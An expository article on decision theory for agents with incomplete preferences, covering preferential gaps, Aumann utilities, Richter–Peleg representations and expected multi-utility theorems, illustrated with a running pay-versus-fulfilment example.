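# Representation theorems and decision rules for agents with incomplete preferences

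## What it means for preferences to be incomplete

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such agents through its completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one option or regard both as equally good for every pair. The theory of incomplete preferences drops this axiom and examines how much of the standard theory can be kept. Economists use it to model choice under uncertainty, philosophers of value use it to study goods that are hard to compare, and proposals for AI that does not resist shutdown, such as Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, use it to describe an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run.

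### Four relations from one

The basic relation is weak preference, "at least as preferred as", written ≽. Theorists usually assume it is reflexive, meaning that x ≽ x for every option x, and transitive, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a preorder. In a preorder, there can be pairs of options x and y for which neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, defines the remaining relations from this single one. For any x and y, either statement, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, may be true or false, which leaves four cases:

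- only x ≽ y is true: the agent strictly prefers x to y;
- only y ≽ x is true: the agent strictly prefers y to x;
- both are true: the agent is indifferent between x and y;
- neither is true: the agent has a preferential gap between x and y.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are incomplete if there is a gap, which is a pair of options where the agent has no weak preference in either direction. A gap differs from indifference, where the agent weakly prefers each option to the other. The two are easy to confuse because neither involves a strict preference, and because "I don't mind which" can express either.

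One way to construct an incomplete preorder is to give every outcome two scores and have the agent weakly prefer one outcome to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes a choice between careers in which law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and the person choosing has no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment. Let the first score stand for pay and the second for fulfilment. A is a job in law, B is a life of poetry, A+ and B+ are slightly better versions of the two, C is a middling job, and D is A without what little fulfilment it has.

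| Outcome | Scores | The agent strictly prefers it to | The agent has a gap between it and |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4,1) | D | B, B+, C |
| A+ | (5,2) | A, C, D | B, B+ |
| B | (1,4) | none | A, A+, C, D |
| B+ | (2,5) | B, C | A, A+, D |
| C | (2,2) | none | A, B, D |
| D | (4,0) | none | B, B+, C |

A scores higher than B on the first score (4 against 1) but lower on the second (1 against 4). Neither is at least as high on both, so the agent has a gap between them. A+ is higher than A on both scores, so the agent strictly prefers it to A. But A+ is still lower than B on the second score (2 against 4), so the agent also has a gap between A+ and B. Of the fifteen pairs, six are strict preferences and nine are gaps. There are no indifferences, because under this rule the agent is indifferent only between outcomes with identical scores.

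The rule is stricter than most real agents' preferences. A job in law scoring (1000,3) would still not beat B, since no amount of pay makes up for any loss of fulfilment. Lederman, who uses the same ordering for bundles of apples and oranges, calls this implausible for many applications but adopts it to keep the first results simple. An agent with rough exchange rates, which settle comparisons when the differences are large but not when they are small, also has gaps, but fewer.

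### Mild sweetening

The change from A to A+ is a mild sweetening, meaning a small improvement to one option. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, transitivity implies that the agent strictly prefers A+ to B, however small the improvement. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, it follows that A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ were also true, then A ≽ B would imply A ≽ A+, and A+ would not be an improvement on A. This argument doesn't apply when the agent has a gap between A and B, because it requires a weak preference between them and a gap means there is none.

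Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, illustrate the difference with an example. Your mother is in the path of a flood, your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one. You are equally close to both and have no preference about which of them lives. You then recall that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, so it makes saving your father slightly better. If the two rescues had been exactly equal in value, the counselling would break the tie and you would have to save your father. That conclusion seems wrong to many people, and Bales and colleagues infer that the two rescues were never equal in value.

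A sweetening can also close a gap. The agent has a gap between A and C because A is ahead on pay and C on fulfilment, but it strictly prefers A+ to C because the improvement to (5,2) brings A+ level with C on fulfilment while keeping it ahead on pay. So a lack of preference that survives a sweetening was a gap, but one that ends with a sweetening may have been either a gap or indifference.

It also follows that the absence of preference is not transitive. The agent has no preference between A+ and B and none between B and A, but it prefers A+ to A. Indifference is transitive in a preorder, and much everyday reasoning about ties relies on that ("these two are the same to me, and so are those two, so take any").

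One can also draw the distinction starting from strict preference. In the definition that Bales and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Broome, two things are equal in value when neither is better, anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. A and B fail this test because A+ is better than A but not better than B. The two approaches give the same answer for all fifteen pairs in the table, but they can differ when there are few options to compare with. If A, C and A+ were the only outcomes, A and C would compare alike with A+ and so count as equal, although neither is at least as high as the other on both scores.

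### Lotteries and the role of completeness

Most decisions have uncertain results, so the theory needs preferences over lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, with known probabilities: a half chance of A and a half chance of B, for instance. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives it probability one. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem about such preferences. It rests on four axioms:

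- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

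An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a real number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit.

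With finitely many outcomes, the proof shows how to measure utility. We rank the outcomes from worst to best and assign 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. For each outcome in between, we find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. Completeness ensures that the outcomes can be ranked and, together with continuity, that such a p exists.

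In the running example the first step already fails: A+ and B+ are both at the top, with a gap between them. The second step can fail even where the first succeeds. Take only D, A and A+, which the agent ranks in that order without any gap, and suppose that it compares lotteries by their expected scores, again requiring the higher figure on both. A lottery with chance p of A+ and 1 − p of D has expected scores (4 + p, 2p), against (4,1) for A. At p = 0 the lottery is simply D, and the agent prefers A. From p = ½ upwards the lottery is ahead on the first score and at least level on the second, so the agent prefers the lottery. At every p between 0 and ½ the lottery is ahead on one score and behind on the other. There is no break-even point, only a stretch of gaps, and the recipe assigns A no utility at all. (Continuity in the form stated above fails here along with completeness, so its exact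 wording matters a good deal more once preferences have gaps.)

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory for agents with incomplete preferences and gave an everyday example. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a 75–25 lottery between coffee and tea, prefers the lottery to cocoa when the odds are 25–75, and is unwilling to specify the break-even odds any more precisely.

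No real-valued function u can represent the agent's preferences exactly, so that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so any values u assigned to A and B would imply either a preference or indifference between them, and the agent has neither. For example, adding the two scores gives 5 for both A and B and 7 for A+. The sum therefore ranks A equal to B and A+ above B, but the agent holds neither ranking. The sum does preserve all six of the agent's strict preferences, but it doesn't distinguish them from the rankings it adds.

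### Doubts about completeness

Whether to model agents with incomplete preferences is a separate question from whether rational agents may have such preferences, and opinions on these questions differ. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, consider it beyond dispute that allowing for incomplete preferences is important. Francis and Gustafsson defend a principle for choosing between lotteries when preferences are incomplete, but they think it far from clear that rationality permits incomplete preferences.

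Von Neumann and Morgenstern, as quoted by McCarthy and colleagues, found it "very dubious" that their own completeness axiom is an appropriate idealisation, or even a convenient one. Aumann thought that all the axioms of utility theory misdescribe real people, but that completeness is the one "we find … hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some choices are so hypothetical that the agent will never face them, and others are so complex that it might prefer to make no decision, so he questioned whether rationality requires a preference in these cases. His remark still motivates new work, such as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), which opens with it and studies preferences over acts in a quantum setting.

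*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives evidence for the descriptive half of the complaint. It reports an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose directly, 48% chose the full clean-up. When they asked another 170 people for the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, only 12% of the answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count this as incompleteness because they define a preference as an attraction that stays stable when irrelevant features of the context change. Someone who defines preference differently could say that each group had complete preferences and that the form of the question changed them. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether people's preferences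 ought to be complete.

For the normative half, Bales and colleagues rely first on cases. If it can be rational to treat the two rescues as incommensurate in value, and doing so means having a gap, then it can be rational to have a gap. Their second case involves no taboo, so it avoids the objection that the flood and the avalanche mislead us because haggling over a parent's life is distasteful whatever one's preferences are. You cannot decide between bowling and a picnic, and you learn that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. It seems that a reasonable person could remain undecided.

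Their other argument is about finite minds. An agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and keeping preferences over all of them coherent would take enormous, perhaps infinite, computing power. Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so completeness cannot be an obligation. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) decline to assume completeness in *Constructive Decision Theory* for a related reason, because the set of possible acts is potentially huge and the decision maker will never consider some of them. The argument from finite minds is weaker than it looks, because a short rule such as "more money is better" ranks infinitely many sums without a separate judgement on each. Having infinitely many preferences is therefore not impossible in itself, but it is difficult to find a rule that covers everything the agent cares about. Bales and colleagues do not expect the argument to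 persuade a defender of orthodox theory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually makes, but most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in the weaker demand that preferences be coherently extendible. This means it must be possible to fill the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement, though the agent need not fill them. The agent in the running example meets this demand, at least for transitivity, because ranking the outcomes by the sum of their scores fills every gap and keeps every strict preference.

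### The argument that an agent must choose in the end

The standard defence of completeness is that an agent has to choose. As Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) write in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, "eventually, a decision will be made." A person offered A or B will take one of them or, if allowed, refuse both, which is also a choice. If preference is whatever choice reveals, completeness is almost a truism. Gilboa and colleagues observe that its remaining content is that the agent will choose the same way again under the same conditions, which no single choice can refute.

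What it means for preferences to be incomplete therefore depends largely on what "preference" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. On that view, someone can choose A over B without judging A to be at least as good as B, as a shopper might when picking a tin from a supermarket shelf. Gilboa and colleagues grant that, without information, it seems more rational to withhold judgement than to pretend to know.

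A theory that described only an agent's judgements would miss how its choices can look intransitive. Suppose the agent prefers A+ to A but does not rank B against either. It picks A from the menu {A, B} and B from the menu {A+, B}. Neither choice goes against its judgements, which form a preorder. But an observer who reads each choice as a weak preference will record A ≽ B and B ≽ A+. Transitivity would then give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+ over A.

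Gilboa and colleagues respond by giving the agent two preference relations. The first contains the preferences the agent could defend to any reasonable person, and it may have gaps. The second governs what the agent does, and it is complete. They compare the first to criminal law and the second to civil law. A criminal court may acquit without settling whether the defendant is guilty, because acquittal is the default. A civil court has no obvious default and must find for one party, even if its reasons would convince fewer people. The need to act shows that an agent with gaps needs some way of choosing across them, but not that it must have had a preference all along. The harder challenge comes from money-pump arguments. There is a long dispute about whether such an agent can lose out through a sequence of choices that are each permissible when taken alone.

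## Aumann's theorem: one utility function that respects an incomplete ranking

Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory can apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences, if those preferences are orderly enough. Since no utility function can match such preferences exactly, he looked for one that never contradicts them. This function gives a higher expected utility to the strictly preferred lottery in any pair, and equal expected utilities to lotteries between which the agent is indifferent. If there is a gap between two lotteries, the function may rank either one higher.

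### The setting and the continuity condition

Aumann worked with mixture spaces. A mixture space is a set of options with a rule for mixing any two of them in any proportion. The rule must behave like ordinary averaging, so that mixing an option with itself changes nothing and a mixture of mixtures reduces to a single mixture. Lotteries are the main example. Drinks made of coffee, milk and sugar in different proportions also form a mixture space, but McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences over them satisfy Independence. The axioms are meant for mixtures that involve uncertainty.

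Aumann assumed that weak preference is a preorder that satisfies Independence and a continuity condition. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, states the continuity condition as follows. If the agent strictly prefers z to y, then for any third lottery x there is some positive probability p at which the agent does not strictly prefer the mixture "x with probability p, otherwise y" to z. Adding a small enough chance of x to y may turn the strict preference into a gap, but it can't reverse the preference.

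The Archimedean axiom is stronger because it requires the strict preference to remain. The agent in the running example, which compares lotteries by their expected scores, satisfies Aumann's condition but violates this axiom. It prefers A to D, but in the earlier lottery between A+ and D, any positive chance of A+ below ½ leaves a gap between the lottery and A. Even a tiny chance of A+ therefore removes the preference for A, though the preference reverses only once that chance reaches ½.

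Now suppose the agent looks at pay first and uses fulfilment only to break ties. It still prefers A to D, but any chance of A+ raises the lottery's expected pay above 4, so the agent prefers the lottery to A at every positive p. No expected utility function can respect these preferences, because it would have to give A a higher value than D but a lower value than lotteries whose expected utility is arbitrarily close to D's. This agent violates Aumann's condition. Herzberg handles some agents of this kind by applying Aumann's theorem to the ordinary outcomes and placing a hierarchy of infinitely valuable outcomes above them, as in Pascal's wager, where any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good.

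### The theorem and what the function leaves open

For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, Aumann's three assumptions guarantee that there is an expected utility function u such that:

- if the agent strictly prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y);
- if the agent is indifferent between x and y, then u(x) = u(y).

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls such a function an Aumann utility.

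The theorem relies mainly on independence, which implies that whether the agent prefers x to y depends only on the change from y to x. The agent's preferences can therefore be described as a list of changes that it counts as improvements. An expected utility function assigns a fixed value to each change. The theorem holds because, given the continuity condition, at least one such function assigns a positive value to every strict improvement and zero to every change the agent is indifferent to.

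In the running example, an improvement is a change that raises at least one expected score and lowers neither. Any positive price for pay and any positive price for fulfilment will therefore do, and the agent's Aumann utilities are the weighted sums of the two scores with both weights positive (plus a constant, which makes no difference). Three of them are:

| Outcome | Scores | Pay + fulfilment | 2 × pay + fulfilment | Pay + 2 × fulfilment |
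|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4,1) | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| A+ | (5,2) | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| B | (1,4) | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| B+ | (2,5) | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| C | (2,2) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| D | (4,0) | 4 | 8 | 4 |

All three columns preserve the agent's six strict preferences, but they differ on the pairs the agent leaves unranked. A and B tie on the plain sum, but doubling the weight on pay puts A ahead, and doubling the weight on fulfilment puts B ahead. A+ beats B on the plain sum, ties with it at 9 when fulfilment has double weight, and loses 11 to 13 when fulfilment has triple weight. Even complete preferences leave open the zero point and unit of utility. These preferences also leave open the rate at which pay trades against fulfilment, because the agent has not settled it.

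The two implications therefore hold in only one direction. If u(x) > u(y), the agent either strictly prefers x to y or has a preferential gap between them. If u(x) = u(y), the agent is either indifferent or has a gap. Recovering the agent's preferences requires a set of utility functions rather than a single one.

### Using the function to choose

Evren, following Aumann, sees the main merit of such a function in its use for choice. Any option that maximises an Aumann utility on a menu is maximal, meaning that the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it, because a strictly preferred option would have a higher utility. This argument uses only the first of the two implications, so it would hold even if the function gave different utilities to options between which the agent is indifferent. An agent with incomplete preferences, or someone acting for it, can therefore choose one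 permissible option by ordinary maximisation.

The method does not find every permissible option. On the menu {A, B, C} all three are maximal, but no Aumann utility selects C. C does at least as well as A only if fulfilment weighs at least twice as much as pay, and at least as well as B only if pay weighs at least twice as much as fulfilment. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

Evren gives an example with the same structure. Klaus must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether the speaker prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant is good for meat, another is good for vegetarian food, and a third serves both at a lower quality. Klaus has a gap between any two of them, so the third is maximal. But if the third is bad enough, he strictly prefers tossing a coin between the other two. C is like the third restaurant, because a coin toss between A and B has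 expected scores of (2.5, 2.5), which beat C's (2, 2). Whether C's absence is a defect of the method depends on whether the agent can randomise. If it can, lotteries between A and B are effectively available, and C is no longer maximal.

The trouble disappears in some cases, but not all, once the menu contains all mixtures of its members. As part of Theorem B in his 1962 paper, Aumann claimed that if a menu consists of a finite list of lotteries and all their mixtures, every maximal lottery on it maximises some Aumann utility. In a 1964 correction, he reported that Theorem B "is false as it stands" and gave two ways to repair it. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as the two expected scores do in the running example, or if either of two stronger conditions from the 1962 paper replaces the continuity condition. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction.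 *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) identifies the false part as the step from "maximal" to "maximises some Aumann utility". The converse, that every maximiser of an Aumann utility is maximal, still holds, and the correction did not affect the existence theorem.

More than fifty years later, Aumann (2019) published a further one-page note, *Another Corrigendum to "Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom"*, which the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* describe as correcting "a minor error" in the original article.

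With the repair in place, every maximal lottery on a flat-sided menu in the running example maximises some Aumann utility. If the menu contains A, B, C and all their mixtures, the maximal lotteries are those that mix only A and B, and the plain sum gives them all the top value of 5. Menus with curved edges remain a problem even with finitely many outcomes, as Evren shows with a menu of lotteries over just three outcomes. In the running example, suppose the menu is the disc of all lotteries whose expected scores lie within half a point of (3, 2.5). A lottery at the top of the disc, with expected scores (3, 3), is maximal because every other point on the disc has a lower fulfilment score. But it maximises no Aumann utility. If pay has any positive weight, moving a little to the right along the rim gains more in pay than it loses in fulfilment, since the rim is level at the top. Only a function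 that ignored pay would select (3, 3), and it would rank A+ and C equally although the agent strictly prefers A+.

Evren also gives an example with infinitely many outcomes in which maximal lotteries that no Aumann utility selects can be found arbitrarily close to any lottery.

### The same idea without lotteries

The two implications don't involve probability, so they also make sense for outcomes that the agent never mixes. A real-valued function that satisfies them is called a Richter–Peleg representation, after Marcel Richter, who studied such functions in 1966 as part of the theory of rational choice, and Bezalel Peleg, who gave conditions for their existence in 1970. Every Aumann utility, treated as a function on lotteries, is a Richter–Peleg representation. But a Richter–Peleg representation need not average utilities by probability, as long as it orders the options in a way the two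 implications allow.

When there are finitely many options and the preferences form a preorder, we can construct such a utility function by counting. Each option's utility is the number of options, itself included, to which the agent weakly prefers it. In the running example, A+ gets 4, B+ gets 3, A gets 2, and B, C and D get 1 each. This respects all six strict preferences. It also ranks A above B, but only because the outcomes include D, a worse version of A. The method fails for lotteries. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of B+ has expected scores (3.5, 2), as does a lottery with an even chance of A+ or C. The agent is indifferent between these lotteries, but their expected counts are 2.25 and 2.5.

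When the set of options is infinite, there may be no such function. Suppose pay and fulfilment can each take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent again uses fulfilment only to break ties in pay. For each level of pay, a Richter–Peleg representation would assign one number to the job with no fulfilment and a higher number to the job with full fulfilment. The intervals between these pairs of numbers could not overlap, because the agent always prefers more pay. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many intervals and only countably many fractions. These preferences are complete, so the problem does not come from gaps in the ranking.

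A similar obstacle limits Aumann's theorem. He showed that his continuity condition does not guarantee a utility function in mixture spaces of uncountable dimension. McCarthy and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that even when a set of expected utility functions represents the preferences exactly, there may be no single function that respects every strict preference. Their counterexample contains an uncountable sequence of options, each strictly preferred to all the later ones, and the argument about fractions applies to it. Under stronger continuity assumptions, an Aumann utility exists for many infinite sets of outcomes, including all sums of money up to some maximum.

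### When a Richter–Peleg representation exists

Gorno and Monteiro give a necessary and sufficient condition. For a preorder, the condition involves sorting options into layers. No layer may contain a strictly ranked pair, and if some option in one layer beats some option in another, no option in the second may beat one in the first. If x is strictly preferred to y, a layer separates them when x is weakly preferred to some option in the layer and y is not strictly preferred to any option in it. In the running example, the plain sum sorts the options into {C, D}, {A, B} and {A+, B+}, and the layer {A, B} separates A+ from A.

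If countably many layers separate every strictly ranked pair, a representation follows. The layers are numbered, and each option gets points for every layer containing something it is weakly preferred to, and the same number again for every layer containing something it is strictly preferred to. The points halve from each layer to the next so that the total stays finite. Gorno and Monteiro prove that a preorder has a Richter–Peleg representation exactly when such a set of layers exists, possibly after extra options are added. The extra options matter only when preferences are incomplete. For complete preferences, each layer is a group of equally good options, and the condition becomes the one that the economist Gérard Debreu found in 1954.

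Their theorem also covers preferences that are not transitive, for instance because an observer has recorded only some of the agent's comparisons. For these preferences, it also requires that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict one. This condition excludes someone who is indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next, which has one more grain of sugar, but strictly prefers the first cup to the hundredth. If that person cannot compare neighbouring cups, rather than being indifferent between them, there is no such cycle.

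Gorno and Monteiro apply their condition to infinite sequences of generations, each with a welfare level between 0 and 1. A planner wants a numerical score for these sequences that rises whenever one generation gains and none loses, and that stays the same when finitely many generations swap places. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such score exists. Gorno and Monteiro show that the score would be a Richter–Peleg representation of an incomplete preorder that fails their condition. Complete rankings with both properties do exist, but no real-valued function represents them.

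Gorno and Monteiro also show that if a preorder has any Richter–Peleg representation, then for each menu it has one whose maximisers are exactly the maximal options on that menu. For the menu {A, B, C, D}, we can give A, B and C the value 2, D the value 1, and A+ and B+ the value 3. This function respects every strict preference and selects A, B and C, the three maximal options.

However, mild sweetening means that the function has to vary with the menu. Both options are maximal in {A, B}, so a function that worked for every menu would have to give A and B the same utility. Both options are also maximal in {A+, B}, so it would have to give A+ and B the same utility. A+ and A would then have the same utility, although the agent strictly prefers A+.

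For any single option, however, some Richter–Peleg representation makes it a maximiser on every menu where it is maximal. The values just given do this for C, which is maximal on any menu that includes C but neither A+ nor B+. No Aumann utility can do this for C. It must value a coin toss between A and B at the average of the two, and the agent strictly prefers that toss to C, so at least one of A and B must have a higher value than C.

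## Representing an incomplete agent by a set of utility functions

An Aumann utility ranks options that the agent leaves unranked, so we cannot recover the agent's preferences from it. A set of utility functions, called a multi-utility representation, can represent those preferences exactly. The agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set assigns the first at least as much utility as the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered something similar, with a list of numbers for each option instead of a single number, but they did not develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem from which most later work starts.

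### The theorem

The theorem applies to lotteries over a compact metric space of outcomes, which is a set with distances between its points where every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. Examples include any finite set and the set of all sums of money between zero and a million dollars. The agent's weak preference must be a preorder on the lotteries that satisfies Independence and closedness. Closedness means that if the agent weakly prefers pₙ to qₙ for every n, and pₙ converges to p and qₙ to q, then it weakly prefers p to q.

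Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Eₚ[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here Eₚ[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. If the preferences are also complete, a single function is enough, and the result reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

In the running example, U can consist of just two functions, pay and fulfilment. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of A+ and a one-quarter chance of B has expected pay of ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4 and expected fulfilment of ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = 2.5. The lottery has the same expected pay as A, which scores (4,1), and higher expected fulfilment. Both functions therefore rank the lottery at least as high as A, but only pay ranks A as high as the lottery, so the agent strictly prefers the lottery. There is a gap between the lottery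 and A+, which scores (5,2), because the lottery has lower expected pay but higher expected fulfilment.

### Why the theorem holds

With six outcomes, a lottery is a list of six probabilities. Subtracting the list for q from the list for p gives the change from q to p, which records how much probability each outcome gains or loses. Independence makes the direction of this change the only thing that matters. To see why, suppose that the change from q to p is λ times the change from s to r, for some positive number λ. Then p − q = λ(r − s), which rearranges to p + λs = q + λr. Now mix p and q with s:

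p ≽ q if and only if (p + λs)/(1 + λ) ≽ (q + λs)/(1 + λ).

The lottery on the left also equals (q + λr)/(1 + λ). Both sides therefore contain q in the same proportion, so by Independence we can remove it and get r ≽ s. So the agent approves of the change from q to p exactly when it approves of the change from s to r.

We can therefore collect the changes the agent weakly approves of, together with their positive multiples, in one set C. Transitivity and Independence ensure that the sum of two approved changes is also approved, so C is a convex cone, a set that contains all positive multiples and sums of its members. When preferences are complete, the cone fills at least half the space, because the agent approves of every change or its reverse. A gap is a change where neither it nor its reverse lies in the cone.

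Only the expected scores matter to the agent in the running example, so we can draw its cone in the plane, with pay on the horizontal axis and fulfilment on the vertical axis. The cone is the upper right quadrant, including its two edges. Moving from B to A is the change (3,−3), which points down and to the right, and the reverse, (−3,3), points up and to the left, so neither is in the quadrant.

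If the preferences are closed, the cone is closed too, meaning that it contains its own edges. The cone is not closed for the agent who uses fulfilment only to break ties in pay. That agent approves of the changes (0.1,−1), (0.01,−1), (0.001,−1) and so on, since each raises pay, but not of their limit, (0,−1).

Proving that the cone is closed takes the most work. Closedness is assumed only for preferences over lotteries, but the cone also contains multiples of the changes between them. A sequence of these multiples can converge even as the two lotteries behind each change become indistinguishable and the multipliers grow without limit. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes this problem as the technical difficulty behind the main theorems of this kind. He solves it by cancelling whatever probability the two lotteries share. The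 multiplier then equals the total probability moved, so it stays bounded if the multiples converge.

The last step recovers the preferences from the cone. Suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, so the change from q to p lies outside C. Because C is closed and convex, a separation theorem provides a flat surface through the origin with all of C on one side and this change strictly on the other. The surface corresponds to a linear function of changes in probability, which is a utility function because it assigns a fixed value to each unit of probability on each outcome. It gives no change in C a negative value, so it respects every weak preference, but it ranks p below q. Taking one of these functions for every such pair p and q gives the set U. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the compact metric space ensures that the linear functions come from continuous utility functions.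 Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, compares these functions to price vectors, which put a value on every trade and never count a trade the agent favours as a loss.

The agent does not prefer A to B, because the change from B to A, (3,−3), has a value of −3 under the fulfilment function. Nor does it prefer B to A, because the reverse change has a value of −3 under the pay function.

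Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had used this cone method in 1998 for mixture spaces in general. Their theorem covers every case with finitely many outcomes, but in other cases it requires the cone to have an interior in a technical sense. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok objected that it was hard to see which condition on preferences would guarantee this.

### How far the preferences determine the set

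A representation can contain redundant functions. In the running example, adding pay + fulfilment to the set leaves the represented preferences unchanged, since the sum cannot fall when neither score falls. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same collection of functions. The collection generated by a set U contains every function obtainable by multiplying members of U by positive numbers, adding them together and adding constants, along with the limits of such functions.

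The picture is again a cone, this time of functions. If pay is an arrow pointing right and fulfilment is an arrow pointing up, every weighted average of the two points somewhere between them and is redundant. The function pay − fulfilment points down and to the right, outside the cone, and adding it changes the preferences. It gives 3 to A and 4 to D, so the agent no longer prefers A to D, although A is better on fulfilment and equal on pay. Each additional function is another condition that a preferred lottery must meet, so adding one can make comparable lotteries incomparable but cannot make incomparable lotteries comparable.

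We can close gaps only by narrowing the cone of functions. Suppose the agent counts a unit of pay as worth at least half a unit of fulfilment and at most two. Its set then consists of 2 × pay + fulfilment and pay + 2 × fulfilment. Five of the nine gaps close, including the one between A+ and B. The table compares the sets on all fifteen pairs of outcomes.

| Functions in the set | Strict preferences | Indifferences | Gaps |
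|---|---|---|---|
| pay; fulfilment | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| pay; fulfilment; pay + fulfilment | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| pay; fulfilment; pay − fulfilment | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 × pay + fulfilment; pay + 2 × fulfilment | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| pay + fulfilment | 12 | 3 | 0 |

A wider cone of functions means a narrower cone of approved changes, and so more pairs of options that the agent cannot rank. When preferences are complete, the cone of functions shrinks to a single ray, and the uniqueness result becomes the familiar one, in which only the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary.

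Each function in the set has its own arbitrary zero point and unit. For example, if we triple every pay score and leave the fulfilment scores alone, the functions still represent the same preferences. So we can meaningfully compare the agent's gain on one function with its loss on another only if something besides the preferences fixes the units.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Closedness is a strong condition when there are infinitely many outcomes, because it covers every convergent sequence of lotteries. Mixture continuity is weaker. It requires that if the agent strictly prefers "x with probability p, otherwise y" to z for every positive p, then it weakly prefers y to z. Aumann's condition is weaker still. With finitely many outcomes, mixture continuity is enough for a multi-utility representation. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it could replace closedness in their theorem.

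McCarthy and colleagues showed that Independence and mixture continuity do not always guarantee a multi-utility representation by expected utility functions. Whether they do depends on dimension, the number of independent directions in which a lottery can change. Lotteries over six outcomes have dimension five, because the first five probabilities fix the sixth. The two conditions guarantee a representation if the dimension is finite or countably infinite, but every mixture space of uncountable dimension has a preorder that satisfies both and has no such representation. Lotteries over the sums of money between zero and a million dollars, for example, have uncountable dimension.

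The counterexample begins with one basic change and uncountably many extra changes, all independent of each other. For any group of n extras, the agent approves of the basic change combined with 1/n² of each extra in the group. It also approves of whatever follows from these approvals by Independence and transitivity, but not of the basic change on its own.

To represent this, some utility function would have to give the basic change a negative value, say −1, and every package a value of at least zero. The extras in a package of n would then have to add at least 1. Since the package contains only 1/n² of each extra, their full values would have to sum to at least n², and so average at least n. With countably many extras, the values 2, 4, 6 and so on work, because any n of them average more than n. With uncountably many, no values work, because infinitely many extras must have values below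 some fixed number k, and any n of these average less than n once n is greater than k. So every utility function that gives all the approved packages a value of at least zero also gives the basic change a value of at least zero, and no set of such functions can represent the agent's refusal.

Mixture continuity does not exclude this agent because it applies to only one line of mixtures at a time. The packages get close to the basic change only by adding more and more new directions.

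McCarthy and colleagues restore the representation with an axiom called countable domination. One improvement dominates another if some finite multiple of the first is at least as good as the second. The axiom holds if there is a countable list of improvements such that, for any improvement, something on the list dominates it. In the running example, the list needs only the change from A to A+. That change raises both scores, so a large enough multiple of it is at least as good as any other improvement. The change from D to A raises only fulfilment, so it does not dominate improvements in pay. The Archimedean axiom is much stronger because it would require the change from D to A to dominate them.

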